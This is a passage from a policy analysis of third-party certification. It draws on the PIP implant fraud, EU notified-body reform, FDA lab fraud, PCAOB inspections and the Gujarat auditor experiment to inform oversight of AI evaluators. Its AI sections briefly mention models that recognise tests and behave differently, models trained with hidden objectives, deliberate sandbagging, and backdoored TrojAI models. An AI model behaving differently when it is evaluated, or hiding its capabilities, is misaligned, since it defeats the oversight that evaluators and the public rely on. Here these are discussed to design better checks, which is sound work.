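A 1993 EU directive made manufacturers responsible for the safety of their medical devices, but makers of riskier devices also needed a notified body's approval. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and gave it two tasks, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court.

The first task was to audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. TÜV Rheinland approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest-risk class, TÜV Rheinland had a second task, which was to examine PIP's design file describing the implant and its materials. PIP submitted the file on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. The only filling the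 file allowed was a silicone gel from the American company NuSil.

Neither task required TÜV Rheinland to open an implant and analyse the gel. Unlike an evaluator of bicycle helmets, TÜV Rheinland mainly checked that PIP had good procedures and appeared to follow them. Staff of its French subsidiary, which was not a notified body, carried out the audits or took part in them.

### How PIP hid the gel

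PIP began using the undeclared gel in October 2002, according to the French criminal investigation. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP's employees hid the gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. The company also deleted its gel purchases from its computerised records.

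However, PIP did not falsify its records of the approved gel. Its purchases from NuSil fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain NuSil gel, as many as in the previous three years combined.

The fraud was discovered after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. France's medicines agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the design file. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) cites a British finding that the implants ruptured at twice the normal rate.

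Estimates of the number of women affected range from 300,000 in 65 countries (The Local) to 400,000 worldwide (DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*). The French medicines agency, ANSM, announced that a court in Marseille had convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud. Mas received a four-year prison sentence on appeal in 2016.

### What the EU's highest court said a certifier must do

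PIP was insolvent, so many women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, instead. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland and argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

Two German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. The appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland's contract was with PIP alone, and that the purpose of certification was to get devices lawfully onto the market, not to protect patients. It reasoned that if the contract covered strangers like Schmitt, the certifier's liability would have no limit. The court also found no fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

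In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, though the directive gave them the power to do all three. Several parties argued that certifiers were free to decide whether to use these powers. The court accepted that certifiers need some discretion, since the law requires them to be independent and expert, but said their obligations would be "a dead letter" if that discretion had no limits. A certifier that has evidence that a device may not comply must therefore take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate can remain valid.

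On liability, the court held, contrary to the German appeal court, that certification is meant to protect the people who use the devices. But it found that the directive gave those people no right to compensation from a careless certifier, even though it required notified bodies to carry liability insurance. National law therefore decides when a certifier must pay, as long as it does not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make compensation practically impossible. The AI Act has a similar insurance rule, so by the same reasoning a person harmed by a wrongly certified AI system would probably have to rely on national law.

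The ruling requires a certifier to act on evidence but leaves open how the certifier would find it. Much of the evidence against PIP was in business records that the certifier had no general duty to read.

### German courts dismissed the claims

After the EU ruling, the Federal Court of Justice decided that certifiers could rely on a manufacturer's data instead of inspecting the quality of medical products, according to DW. Schmitt received no compensation.

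The last German claim failed in September 2023. By then, more than 240 German decisions had gone in TÜV Rheinland's favour, according to the company's own *PIP breast implants* (2023), and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. Even if the company's count is accurate, the decisions aren't 240 independent views of the evidence, because lower courts tend to follow the country's highest court on the same legal question.

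### French courts contradicted one another

In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to PIP's distributors and about 1,700 women. According to *French PIP/TÜV decision*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the court reasoned that notified bodies perform a public role and in effect guarantee that a product meets a recognised standard of safety. The court considered TÜV Rheinland's job easy because there was only one approved gel to look for. It found that a surprise visit would have uncovered the unapproved gel, and that a proper review of the accounts would have shown that PIP bought too little of the approved one.

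The Toulon court awarded each woman €3,400 while experts assessed the full damage, and TÜV Rheinland paid out €5.8 million, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision. It found that the company had met its obligations, so the women would have to pay the money back, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court then overturned the appeal court's ruling, according to the Associated Press' *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*. Its 2018 decision sent the case to the appeal court in Paris for a new decision, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) explains.

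Meanwhile a much larger group of women had sued. In January 2017 the Toulon court again found TÜV Rheinland liable, this time because it had not checked whether PIP's purchases matched its production. Le Quotidien du Médecin put the cost at €60 million.

Three French appeal courts then gave three different answers within five months in 2021:

- In January, the court in Versailles rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden.
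- In February, the court in Aix-en-Provence upheld the second Toulon decision, although it had cleared the company in 2015. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and provisionally awarded them €3,000 each. It turned away 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).
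- In May, the court in Paris also found the company negligent, but held it liable only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Several hundred women therefore received nothing. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) naturally emphasised the claims that had failed.

The Cour de cassation, which reviews legal reasoning but does not rehear evidence, tried to make the rulings consistent in May 2023. It upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary had been negligent, but quashed the compensation ordered in Aix-en-Provence because the dates contradicted each other. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold since April 2001, even though PIP's fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases at an audit in November 2004.

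On the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) partly quashed the Paris ruling. The court removed the Paris time limit and overturned the entire Versailles ruling, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and sent all these cases to the Lyon appeal court.

### Compensation and later rulings

Some women had received further awards before the cases reached Lyon. In January 2023 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €2,500 each to another 7,000 claimants, or €17.5 million in total, according to La Nación's *Tribunal francés condena a indemizar a otras 7.000 demandantes por prótesis PIP*. Thirteen women whose claims were assessed individually won more, between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each and averaging €16,555, their lawyers said in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

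In January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable, because surprise visits or inspections prompted by the facts might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes French law in the same terms.

French law now firmly supports the principle that a certifier can owe money to people harmed by a wrongful approval, but how much TÜV Rheinland will pay, and to whom, is less certain. It is unclear what the Lyon court has decided, and its judgments can go back to the Cour de cassation on appeal.

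### Was the certifier careless?

TÜV Rheinland's failure has three competing explanations: the fraud was too well hidden for an ordinary audit to catch, the law required too little of certifiers, or TÜV Rheinland was careless.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP carried out a "particularly sophisticated fraud" that also deceived the health authorities, and that it gave the auditors extensive documents showing that it used the declared gel. By this account, TÜV Rheinland's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded the certifier, a finding that became final in 2018.

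A certifier can be deceived and still be negligent. The criminal courts had to decide whether PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, while the civil courts had to decide whether a careful certifier would have been deceived. PIP's concealment had obvious weaknesses. Its staff hid the gel only before announced visits, and asking NuSil about its deliveries would have shown that the implants contained something other than NuSil's gel. The medicines agency uncovered the fraud in two days, although its inspectors had the advantage of arriving after doctors had noticed the ruptures.

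The second explanation has more support. The law let a certifier go ten years without making a surprise visit, and it let manufacturers choose their certifier, so a certifier that made surprise visits might have lost clients to one that did not. The EU evidently saw this weakness, because CMS notes that in 2013 it told certifiers to make surprise visits and check samples. TÜV Rheinland's narrow duties did not require it to look, but it chose not to look even though it already had the power to visit unannounced, check samples and demand any information it needed.

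The best evidence of carelessness is the year in which PIP bought no approved gel. TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing purchases with production was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other products from NuSil, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to work out how much gel each kind needed, then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. Under professional standards, auditors only had to sample documents, question staff and follow a few randomly chosen batches, unless they already had reason to be suspicious.

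That would be a good answer if PIP had bought slightly too little gel, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none and produced three times its usual output. PIP would have needed an enormous stock of gel, and it had been buying less since 2002. The company's own auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

Other warning signs were less clear. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had also pointed to a temporary suspension of PIP's silicone implants in France, the American authorities' refusal to allow them on the market, and reports of ruptures in Britain. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it about the American decision and that reports of faulty devices did not go to certifiers. It also said that PIP's rupture rate was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, similar to other manufacturers' rates,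 and rose only at the end of 2009. If these figures are right, injuries would not have revealed the fraud for seven years. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle these points because the gel purchases were enough.

The courts also worked from different facts. The German courts assumed that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, whereas the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed the evidence there. This difference can decide a case under the EU ruling, because a certifier that overlooks evidence in the records has failed in its duty, while one that never opens them has no evidence to act on. The rule could therefore reward certifiers for inspecting less. Requiring a few basic cross-checks in every audit would remove that incentive.

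The law explains why nobody made a surprise visit, but carelessness best explains why the November 2004 audit missed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland has a better excuse for missing it in the first two years, when the records were less damning.

### What carries over to AI

Many AI audits, including those for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and most of the work Illinois will require, also check procedures. PIP would have looked good in such an audit if the auditor trusted its documents. A school or hospital that sees a certificate should therefore ask whether anyone tested the AI system itself.

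The EU's AI Act requires more of notified bodies than the old medical device directive did, because they must sometimes test a biometric system themselves. But they have to do this only after they notice something wrong with the developer's tests, and a dishonest developer would submit results that looked fine, as PIP did with its paperwork.

Announced tests are another shared weakness. A developer knows which version of its model an evaluator is testing, and could add safeguards to that version that its customers never get. An evaluator can reduce this risk by buying ordinary access under another name and repeating some of the tests. Unlike implants, some recent models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

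NuSil's delivery records were valuable because PIP did not control them. AI evaluators could look for similar evidence, for example by comparing the training runs a developer has disclosed with the computing power it rented from a cloud provider. The lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose includes little checking of this kind, so an auditor at that level would probably have missed PIP's fraud too.

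The FRONTIER Act, one of the American proposals, would give licensed evaluators an immunity that would probably have blocked the women's claims if French law had contained it. Without immunity, a small evaluator could face damages many times larger than its fees. Insurance would help, but CMS expected greater liability to make certification slower and more expensive. Evaluators that can be sued only for wrongful approvals would also have a reason to refuse good systems.

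Even where the law allows claims, an injured person may struggle to prove which product caused the harm. Thousands of women could not show that they had the certified implant. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice might have to show which version gave it, long after the developer had replaced that version.

### What does not carry over

A laboratory could have settled whether PIP used the approved material by comparing it with the gel from one implant. There is no such reference for a general-purpose AI model, so an evaluator could make a surprise visit, get full access to the model and still disagree with the developer about what the results mean.

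PIP also knew it was breaking the rules, whereas an AI developer may honestly not know what its model can do. In that case, surprise visits and other checks designed to catch lying will not help much, and better test methods matter more.

The PIP case is weak evidence of how often certifiers make mistakes, because it became famous for the size of the failure. It cannot show how many unsafe devices notified bodies approve or how many safe ones they delay.

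Surgeons must remove faulty implants one patient at a time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once, so a wrongful approval may be easier to reverse if somebody discovers it in time. This advantage disappears when people can download the model and run it themselves.

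## Whether supervision finds bad laboratories and auditors

French medicines inspectors discovered PIP's fraud, which the authorities supervising its certifier had missed. Most schemes for AI evaluators nevertheless rely on supervision. California, for instance, will be able to suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest or poor documentation, but only if someone notices them. Medical certifiers, testing laboratories and financial auditors have been supervised for years, so their history gives some idea of how often supervisors notice such problems.

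### European notified bodies after PIP

In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed to tighten supervision under the existing law. Each country began by re-examining its own notified bodies. By the end of the year, nearly all the countries whose bodies handled high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' designations, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). At least eight countries demanded corrections or narrowed what a body could certify, and one body asked to give up its designation.

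From early 2013, experts from the Commission and other countries joined the national authorities on their visits. These joint assessments found between 5 and 20 faults at every body. In about half the countries they found major faults, up to six at a single body. The most common problems were weak evidence that staff were qualified, shallow reviews of manufacturers' clinical data and poor sampling of technical files.

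The contrast with 2012 suggests that outsiders find problems that a national authority misses or tolerates. However, a thorough inspection of any large organisation will find some faults, so major faults are better evidence. The first round was also voluntary and usually covered one body per country, which makes it a poor guide to how many bodies in Europe were bad.

Few bodies lost their designation as a direct result of the joint assessments, but all had to correct their faults. In serious cases the authorities suspended a body or narrowed its scope for a time, and sometimes made it reassess every certificate it had issued. By mid-2014 one had lost its designation completely. Several others had stopped work during 2013 before anyone announced a joint assessment of them. The visiting teams also found weaknesses in some of the national authorities, and at least one member state quickly strengthened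 its own.

The European Commission counted 25 voluntary joint assessments in 23 countries by November 2014. By then its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) had made them compulsory. A country could designate a body, or renew its designation, only after a joint assessment. It also had to monitor the body at set intervals and withdraw the designation if the body no longer met the requirements. One of the first five compulsory assessments ended with the rejection of a new applicant.

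A Commission recommendation from the same day in September 2013 asked notified bodies to make random surprise visits and check samples. It also asked them to compare the amount of raw material a manufacturer had bought with the number of products it had made, where the manufacturer might substitute another material. At PIP, this comparison would have revealed the year in which the company bought no approved gel.

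Certifiers had been slow to use the powers they already had. Of 22 notified bodies assessed in the year to February 2014, only five had ever made a surprise visit. Another 14 had reserved the right to do so in their contracts or terms but had not used it. At meetings in April 2014, after the recommendation, all 42 bodies attending said they had procedures for surprise visits or were finishing them, and most said they had begun trials or real visits. But the Commission admitted, in a statement reproduced in WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, that there was no reliable information on how many visits had taken place or what effect they had.

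### Supervision or the stricter law?

The number of notified bodies fell sharply after PIP, but the EU also replaced its device directives with a stricter law, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes from May 2021. Every notified body needed a new designation to work under it. The timing of the departures helps separate the two causes.

| Date | Notified bodies | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
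| Mid-2014 | 73 | Bodies designated under the main device directive |
| July 2015 | 63 | The same group |
| December 2020 | 49 | Bodies designated under the old directives, except Turkish ones |
| October 2025 | 51 | Bodies designated under the 2017 device law, six of them new |

The first two figures come from *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (Yeo, 2015). Françoise Schlemmer, director of the certifiers' association Team-NB, told Yeo that bodies left because they could not meet the new rules, because of a joint assessment or an official audit, or because they merged. She did not say how many left for each reason. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, also reported in *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* (2015) that some bodies had stopped certifying devices after the requirements became stricter.

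Ten bodies therefore disappeared in a year when the new law was still a proposal. Supervision probably caused many of these departures, although some bodies may have left because they expected the law. The fall in numbers between 2015 and 2020 is harder to explain because joint assessments continued while bodies prepared for the new law.

The law itself seems to have removed few of the remaining bodies. Of the 49 still working in December 2020, 44 had applied for designation under the law, according to *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020). By October 2025, about 45 bodies from the old system had obtained designation. The comparison is approximate because the counts cover slightly different groups.

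A departure is also weak evidence that a certifier was bad. A careless firm might leave to avoid an inspection, but a competent small firm might leave because it cannot afford the extra specialists. Schlemmer expected smaller certifiers to have trouble covering every kind of device. Manufacturers had fewer certifiers to choose from and sometimes waited longer.

National authorities audit the remaining notified bodies in their own countries, check staff files and review technical assessments, without direct central oversight. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that the authorities' procedures still differ and lead to different results. The evaluation recorded no major safety crisis since the new law was introduced. But the old system had no consolidated statistics on device safety, so nobody can calculate how many dangerous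 approvals the reforms have prevented.

The EU's AI Act also leaves routine supervision to national authorities. Adding joint assessments would help, especially in countries with only one or two AI evaluators, where the authority has little to compare them with.

### Falsified data at device laboratories

American medical device manufacturers often pay outside laboratories to test whether a product is toxic or causes an allergic reaction. The manufacturers send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they can sell the device. The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) warned that a growing number of laboratories were inventing results or copying them from other submissions. It mentioned numerous laboratories in China and India but gave no figures.

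Six days after that warning, FDA inspectors arrived at Mid-Link, a testing company in Tianjin, China. They noticed records showing that many animals in the same study had gained exactly half a gram between weighings. A study director explained that when the scales would not settle, technicians took the previous day's weight and added a number, according to FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024). Mid-Link's own investigation had already reached much the same conclusion. The investigation's reference number suggests it dated from 2022, so the company may have known about the problem long before the inspection.

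The inspectors found other basic failures. The test method required Mid-Link to calibrate its temperature probes before fever tests on rabbits, but the company had no record of doing so. Bandages that should have held test material against guinea pigs were lying in the animals' bedding. The training records of staff who scored skin reactions contained only zeros, so the company could not show that these staff would recognise a reaction.

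The FDA found the copying by comparing reports from separate studies. Some tests for damage to cells had identical or nearly identical results on different dates. Different groups of guinea pigs, weighed on different dates, had identical sets of body weights. In another study, the figures for bleeding and weight gain in pigs were implausible for healthy animals. The FDA (2025) concluded that Mid-Link had copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data, and said it would reject everything from the laboratory until the company fixed the problem. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists a second Chinese laboratory, SDWH, under the same ban.

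A list of guinea pig weights may look normal in one study but becomes suspicious when the same list turns up in another. The FDA could spot this because it receives data from many manufacturers, and it acknowledged that a single manufacturer might be unable to tell when a laboratory had copied somebody else's results. A supervisor of AI evaluators could do the same if it required them to deposit their test transcripts and scores in one secure place. Without that, an evaluator could reuse one client's results in another client's report, and neither client would be likely to find out.

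It is unclear whether Mid-Link was accredited for the tests. The FDA's letter rejecting its data does not mention accreditation. TEDA (2021), the development zone where the company is based, advertised that more than 100 countries recognised its results but named no accreditation body. The case is therefore poor evidence that accreditation failed. But the FDA, which runs a voluntary scheme for accredited laboratories, tells manufacturers that using one does not replace an independent check of the data.

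Rejecting all of a laboratory's data can also hurt honest manufacturers. Some of Mid-Link's clients may have had to arrange new tests for safe devices with genuine results. The FDA said unreliable data had delayed or reduced patients' access to new devices. Rejecting all of Mid-Link's data was still reasonable, since the FDA could no longer tell which results were real.

### Laboratories barred because of their owners

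The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, took a different approach in its "bad labs" rules of May 2025. Phones, routers and many other devices need FCC certification, and the laboratories that do the certification testing must be accredited and have FCC recognition. Under the 2025 rules, the FCC refuses to recognise a laboratory if a company or government on one of several national security lists controls it or owns at least 10% of it. Laboratories must also disclose anyone who owns 5% or more.

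In September 2025 the FCC began to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories with ties to the Chinese state. An accreditation body had judged these laboratories competent and given them the accreditation that the FCC required. The FCC itself objected to who owned them, and it did not have to show that any of their tests were wrong.

The rules therefore provide no evidence about whether supervisors can find bad testing. They are meant to avoid the need to find it by banning certain owners. Ownership is easier to check than honesty, and if a hostile government asked a laboratory to overlook one flaw in one router, an ordinary inspection would probably never reveal it. But the ban also excludes laboratories that do good work, and it does nothing about a careless laboratory with acceptable owners. As far as is known, the FDA rejected Mid-Link's data because of its contents, not the owners'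 nationality.

AI evaluators could face similar rules, because they may see a developer's unreleased models and security weaknesses. A government might have good reasons to keep foreign-controlled firms from seeing these, but it should not present such a ban as a measure of their competence.

### Inspections of financial audits

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

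The board mostly inspects audits that look risky, such as those of clients that have made a large acquisition or are in financial trouble. It picks some others at random. Inspectors concentrate on the difficult parts of an audit, where they read the auditor's files and question its staff. They do not normally repeat the audit.

In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

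These figures do not mean that 39% of the companies had published false accounts, because an auditor who fails to count the stock in a warehouse may still be right about how much is there. They also do not show how common bad audits are in general, because the inspectors look for risky audits. The improvement may mean that auditors have become more careful, but the inspectors may also have chosen easier audits or become less strict.

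The rates are also a poor measure of wrongful refusals. Inspectors look for missing evidence, so the figures are unlikely to include an auditor that demands too much of a client. If an overseer of AI evaluators copied this approach, it would encourage them to run extra tests and delay approval, whether or not the tests were useful.

A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux offers better evidence that inspection changes auditors' behaviour. Some foreign governments had refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter, though some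 of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary.

Supervisors can find serious problems at an audit firm without removing it. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, permanently barred BF Borgers, an audit firm with hundreds of clients. The SEC found that the firm had ignored auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. Its staff had copied the previous year's working papers and changed the dates. The PCAOB's inspectors had already reported deficiencies in the firm's audits, but it kept its clients until the SEC acted.

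The PCAOB's position has been insecure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that provision out of the final law. The board's chair left that July at the SEC's request. The SEC appointed a new chair and several new members in January 2026 and approved a smaller budget for the year. An AI overseer modeled on the PCAOB would probably face similar pressure, particularly if its budget and leadership depend on whichever government is in power.

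An overseer of AI auditors would also have far fewer audits to inspect. If it inspected six audits of frontier developers in a year, one more bad audit would raise the deficiency rate by 17 percentage points. It would do better to examine every audit closely and publish its findings than to report a rate.

### Testing evaluators on systems with known flaws

The organiser of a proficiency test knows the right answer, whereas inspectors of financial audits seldom do. For instance, the organiser sends a medical laboratory a blood sample whose contents it already knows, then compares the laboratory's result with the known value or with other laboratories' results. Under ISO/IEC 17025, accredited laboratories are expected to take part in such comparisons where these are available and appropriate.

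Suppose an organiser tests evaluators of customer service chatbots by planting ten flaws in an ordinary chatbot. One flaw makes the chatbot reveal another customer's address if the user claims to be a courier, and a second makes it approve refunds that the company's policy forbids. The organiser gives the chatbot to an evaluator, with the time and access the evaluator would have in a normal job.

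The evaluator reports nine problems. Six match planted flaws, so it has missed four of the ten. The organiser investigates the other three and finds one real flaw that nobody had planted and two false alarms. The evaluator should also receive a version without the planted flaws, because an evaluator that fails every chatbot would otherwise look excellent.

Ten planted flaws are too few to measure an evaluator's detection rate precisely. If the flaws were a random sample of those the evaluator might meet, finding six out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true detection rate. Finding sixty out of a hundred would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%. An organiser could reach a hundred flaws by spreading them over many chatbots, but it would have to build and check them all.

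The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. A flaw that the organiser trains into a model may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, or harder if the organiser hides it too well. The organiser must keep the flaws secret and replace them regularly, since evaluators could otherwise practise on old tests. Ideally the evaluator would not know that it was being tested, because it might assign its best staff if it knew. A secret test would need a real developer to pose as an ordinary client.

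Like accreditation, each test would cover only one kind of work. Planting some flaws, such as a tendency to help people make pathogens, could be dangerous, so the organiser would need a harmless substitute or a secure government laboratory.

Researchers have run several exercises that come close to testing AI evaluators. In the TrojAI programme, which an American intelligence research agency began in 2019, NIST gave research teams collections of AI models, some with hidden triggers that made them misbehave. It then scored the teams' detection software on models the teams had not seen. The programme tested software but not the interviews, document checks and human judgement that a full evaluation needs.

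A 2025 exercise at Anthropic was closer to a test of evaluators. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. A poor score can therefore reflect limited access as well as a lack of skill, so an organiser should report each team's access alongside its score.

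Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder version the same year. One group trained models to do badly on tests on purpose, and another group could not reliably distinguish them from weak models. If specialists find this difficult, a regulator could not sensibly require every evaluator to pass such a test yet, but it could publish the scores so that buyers know what evaluators tend to miss.

None of these exercises determined whether an evaluator could keep working. Singapore's accreditation criteria do not mention such a test, and neither California's nor Connecticut's law requires applicants to pass one. California's Government Operations Agency could still add one to its criteria, starting with ordinary products such as chatbots, where planted flaws are easy to make and safe to share.

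## What happens when developers choose and pay their evaluator

A test with planted flaws can show whether an evaluator can find a problem, but not whether it will report the problem to a client that pays its fee and could hire somebody else next year. The best evidence on that question comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured how often the auditors told the truth.

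### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme has safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certification every two years. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify firms that file inaccurate reports.

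Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these factories in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 under the existing rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average, often too little to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
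- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories still under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, that share was 23 percentage points lower.

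The readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys suggest how the auditors cheated. Under the old rules, they reported 7% of factories as over the limit, while the colleges' repeat measurements put 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit, where an invented figure attracts little attention. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the invented figures were unfair to clean factories too.

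Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. This complicates accreditation, which judges the firm, because the same certified firm could be fairly honest in one job and dishonest in another, depending on the terms of each job.

The new rules do not seem to have made auditors too harsh. On average their readings were still slightly lower than the repeat measurements, although auditors could still have treated a few factories unfairly. The fixed fee also partly protected factories, since an assigned auditor could not raise its price by threatening a bad report.

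Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom did so when a factory was only slightly over. Honest evaluations of AI systems may likewise change developers' behaviour only where somebody acts on a bad result.

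### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The researchers introduced the changes together because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose their auditors.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could have kept the higher fee and continued to make up results. If auditors had not been assigned, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients. And if the fee had not covered the laboratory work, an assigned auditor would have had little choice but to make up results.

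Two findings hint at the separate effects, though both are weaker evidence than the main experiment. Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors at factories under the old rules also became more accurate if a college had recently rechecked one of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking the auditors' work mattered, whoever paid for it.

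An AI evaluator's accuracy is much harder to score than a waste water auditor's, except on systems with planted flaws. A college can check the auditor's work by measuring the water again a week later. If a fund paid AI evaluators for agreeing with a second evaluator on a disputed question, such as whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, it might reward them for following the fashionable method. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

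### Car inspections and credit ratings

Many American states license private garages to test car exhausts. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. The state restricted the price of a test, so garages could not easily compete on price. But a driver whose car fails can try another garage, and may return to the one that passes it for years of servicing and repairs.

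Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of slightly under 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this rise is larger relative to the number that failed. The researchers estimated that one extra competitor led garages to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

This was not an experiment, and garages cluster in places where cars may differ. The researchers allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. They also found several patterns that are hard to explain without leniency:

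- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate.
- New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Pass rates alone can't show whether competition also protected drivers from garages that failed roadworthy cars to sell repairs. A driver with only one garage nearby has little defence against such a garage, just as a developer with only one possible evaluator would have little defence against a wrongful refusal.

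The New York results still count against the expectation that competition between evaluators will raise standards. Clark and Hadfield wanted private regulators to compete on cost and quality, but these garages competed on leniency because their customers valued it. EU developers can choose their notified body freely, which protects them from a stubborn evaluator but also helps them find a lax one. The risk of leniency is greatest where a test leaves much to judgement, as many AI evaluations do, and where new evaluators are looking for their first clients.

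Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market, and that investors got less accurate information as a result. Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared how an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

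None of these studies randomly assigned agencies to companies, so their evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's. But they found the same problem among large, well-known firms in a heavily scrutinised industry, so it is not limited to cheap audits in one Indian state.

### When reputation restrains leniency
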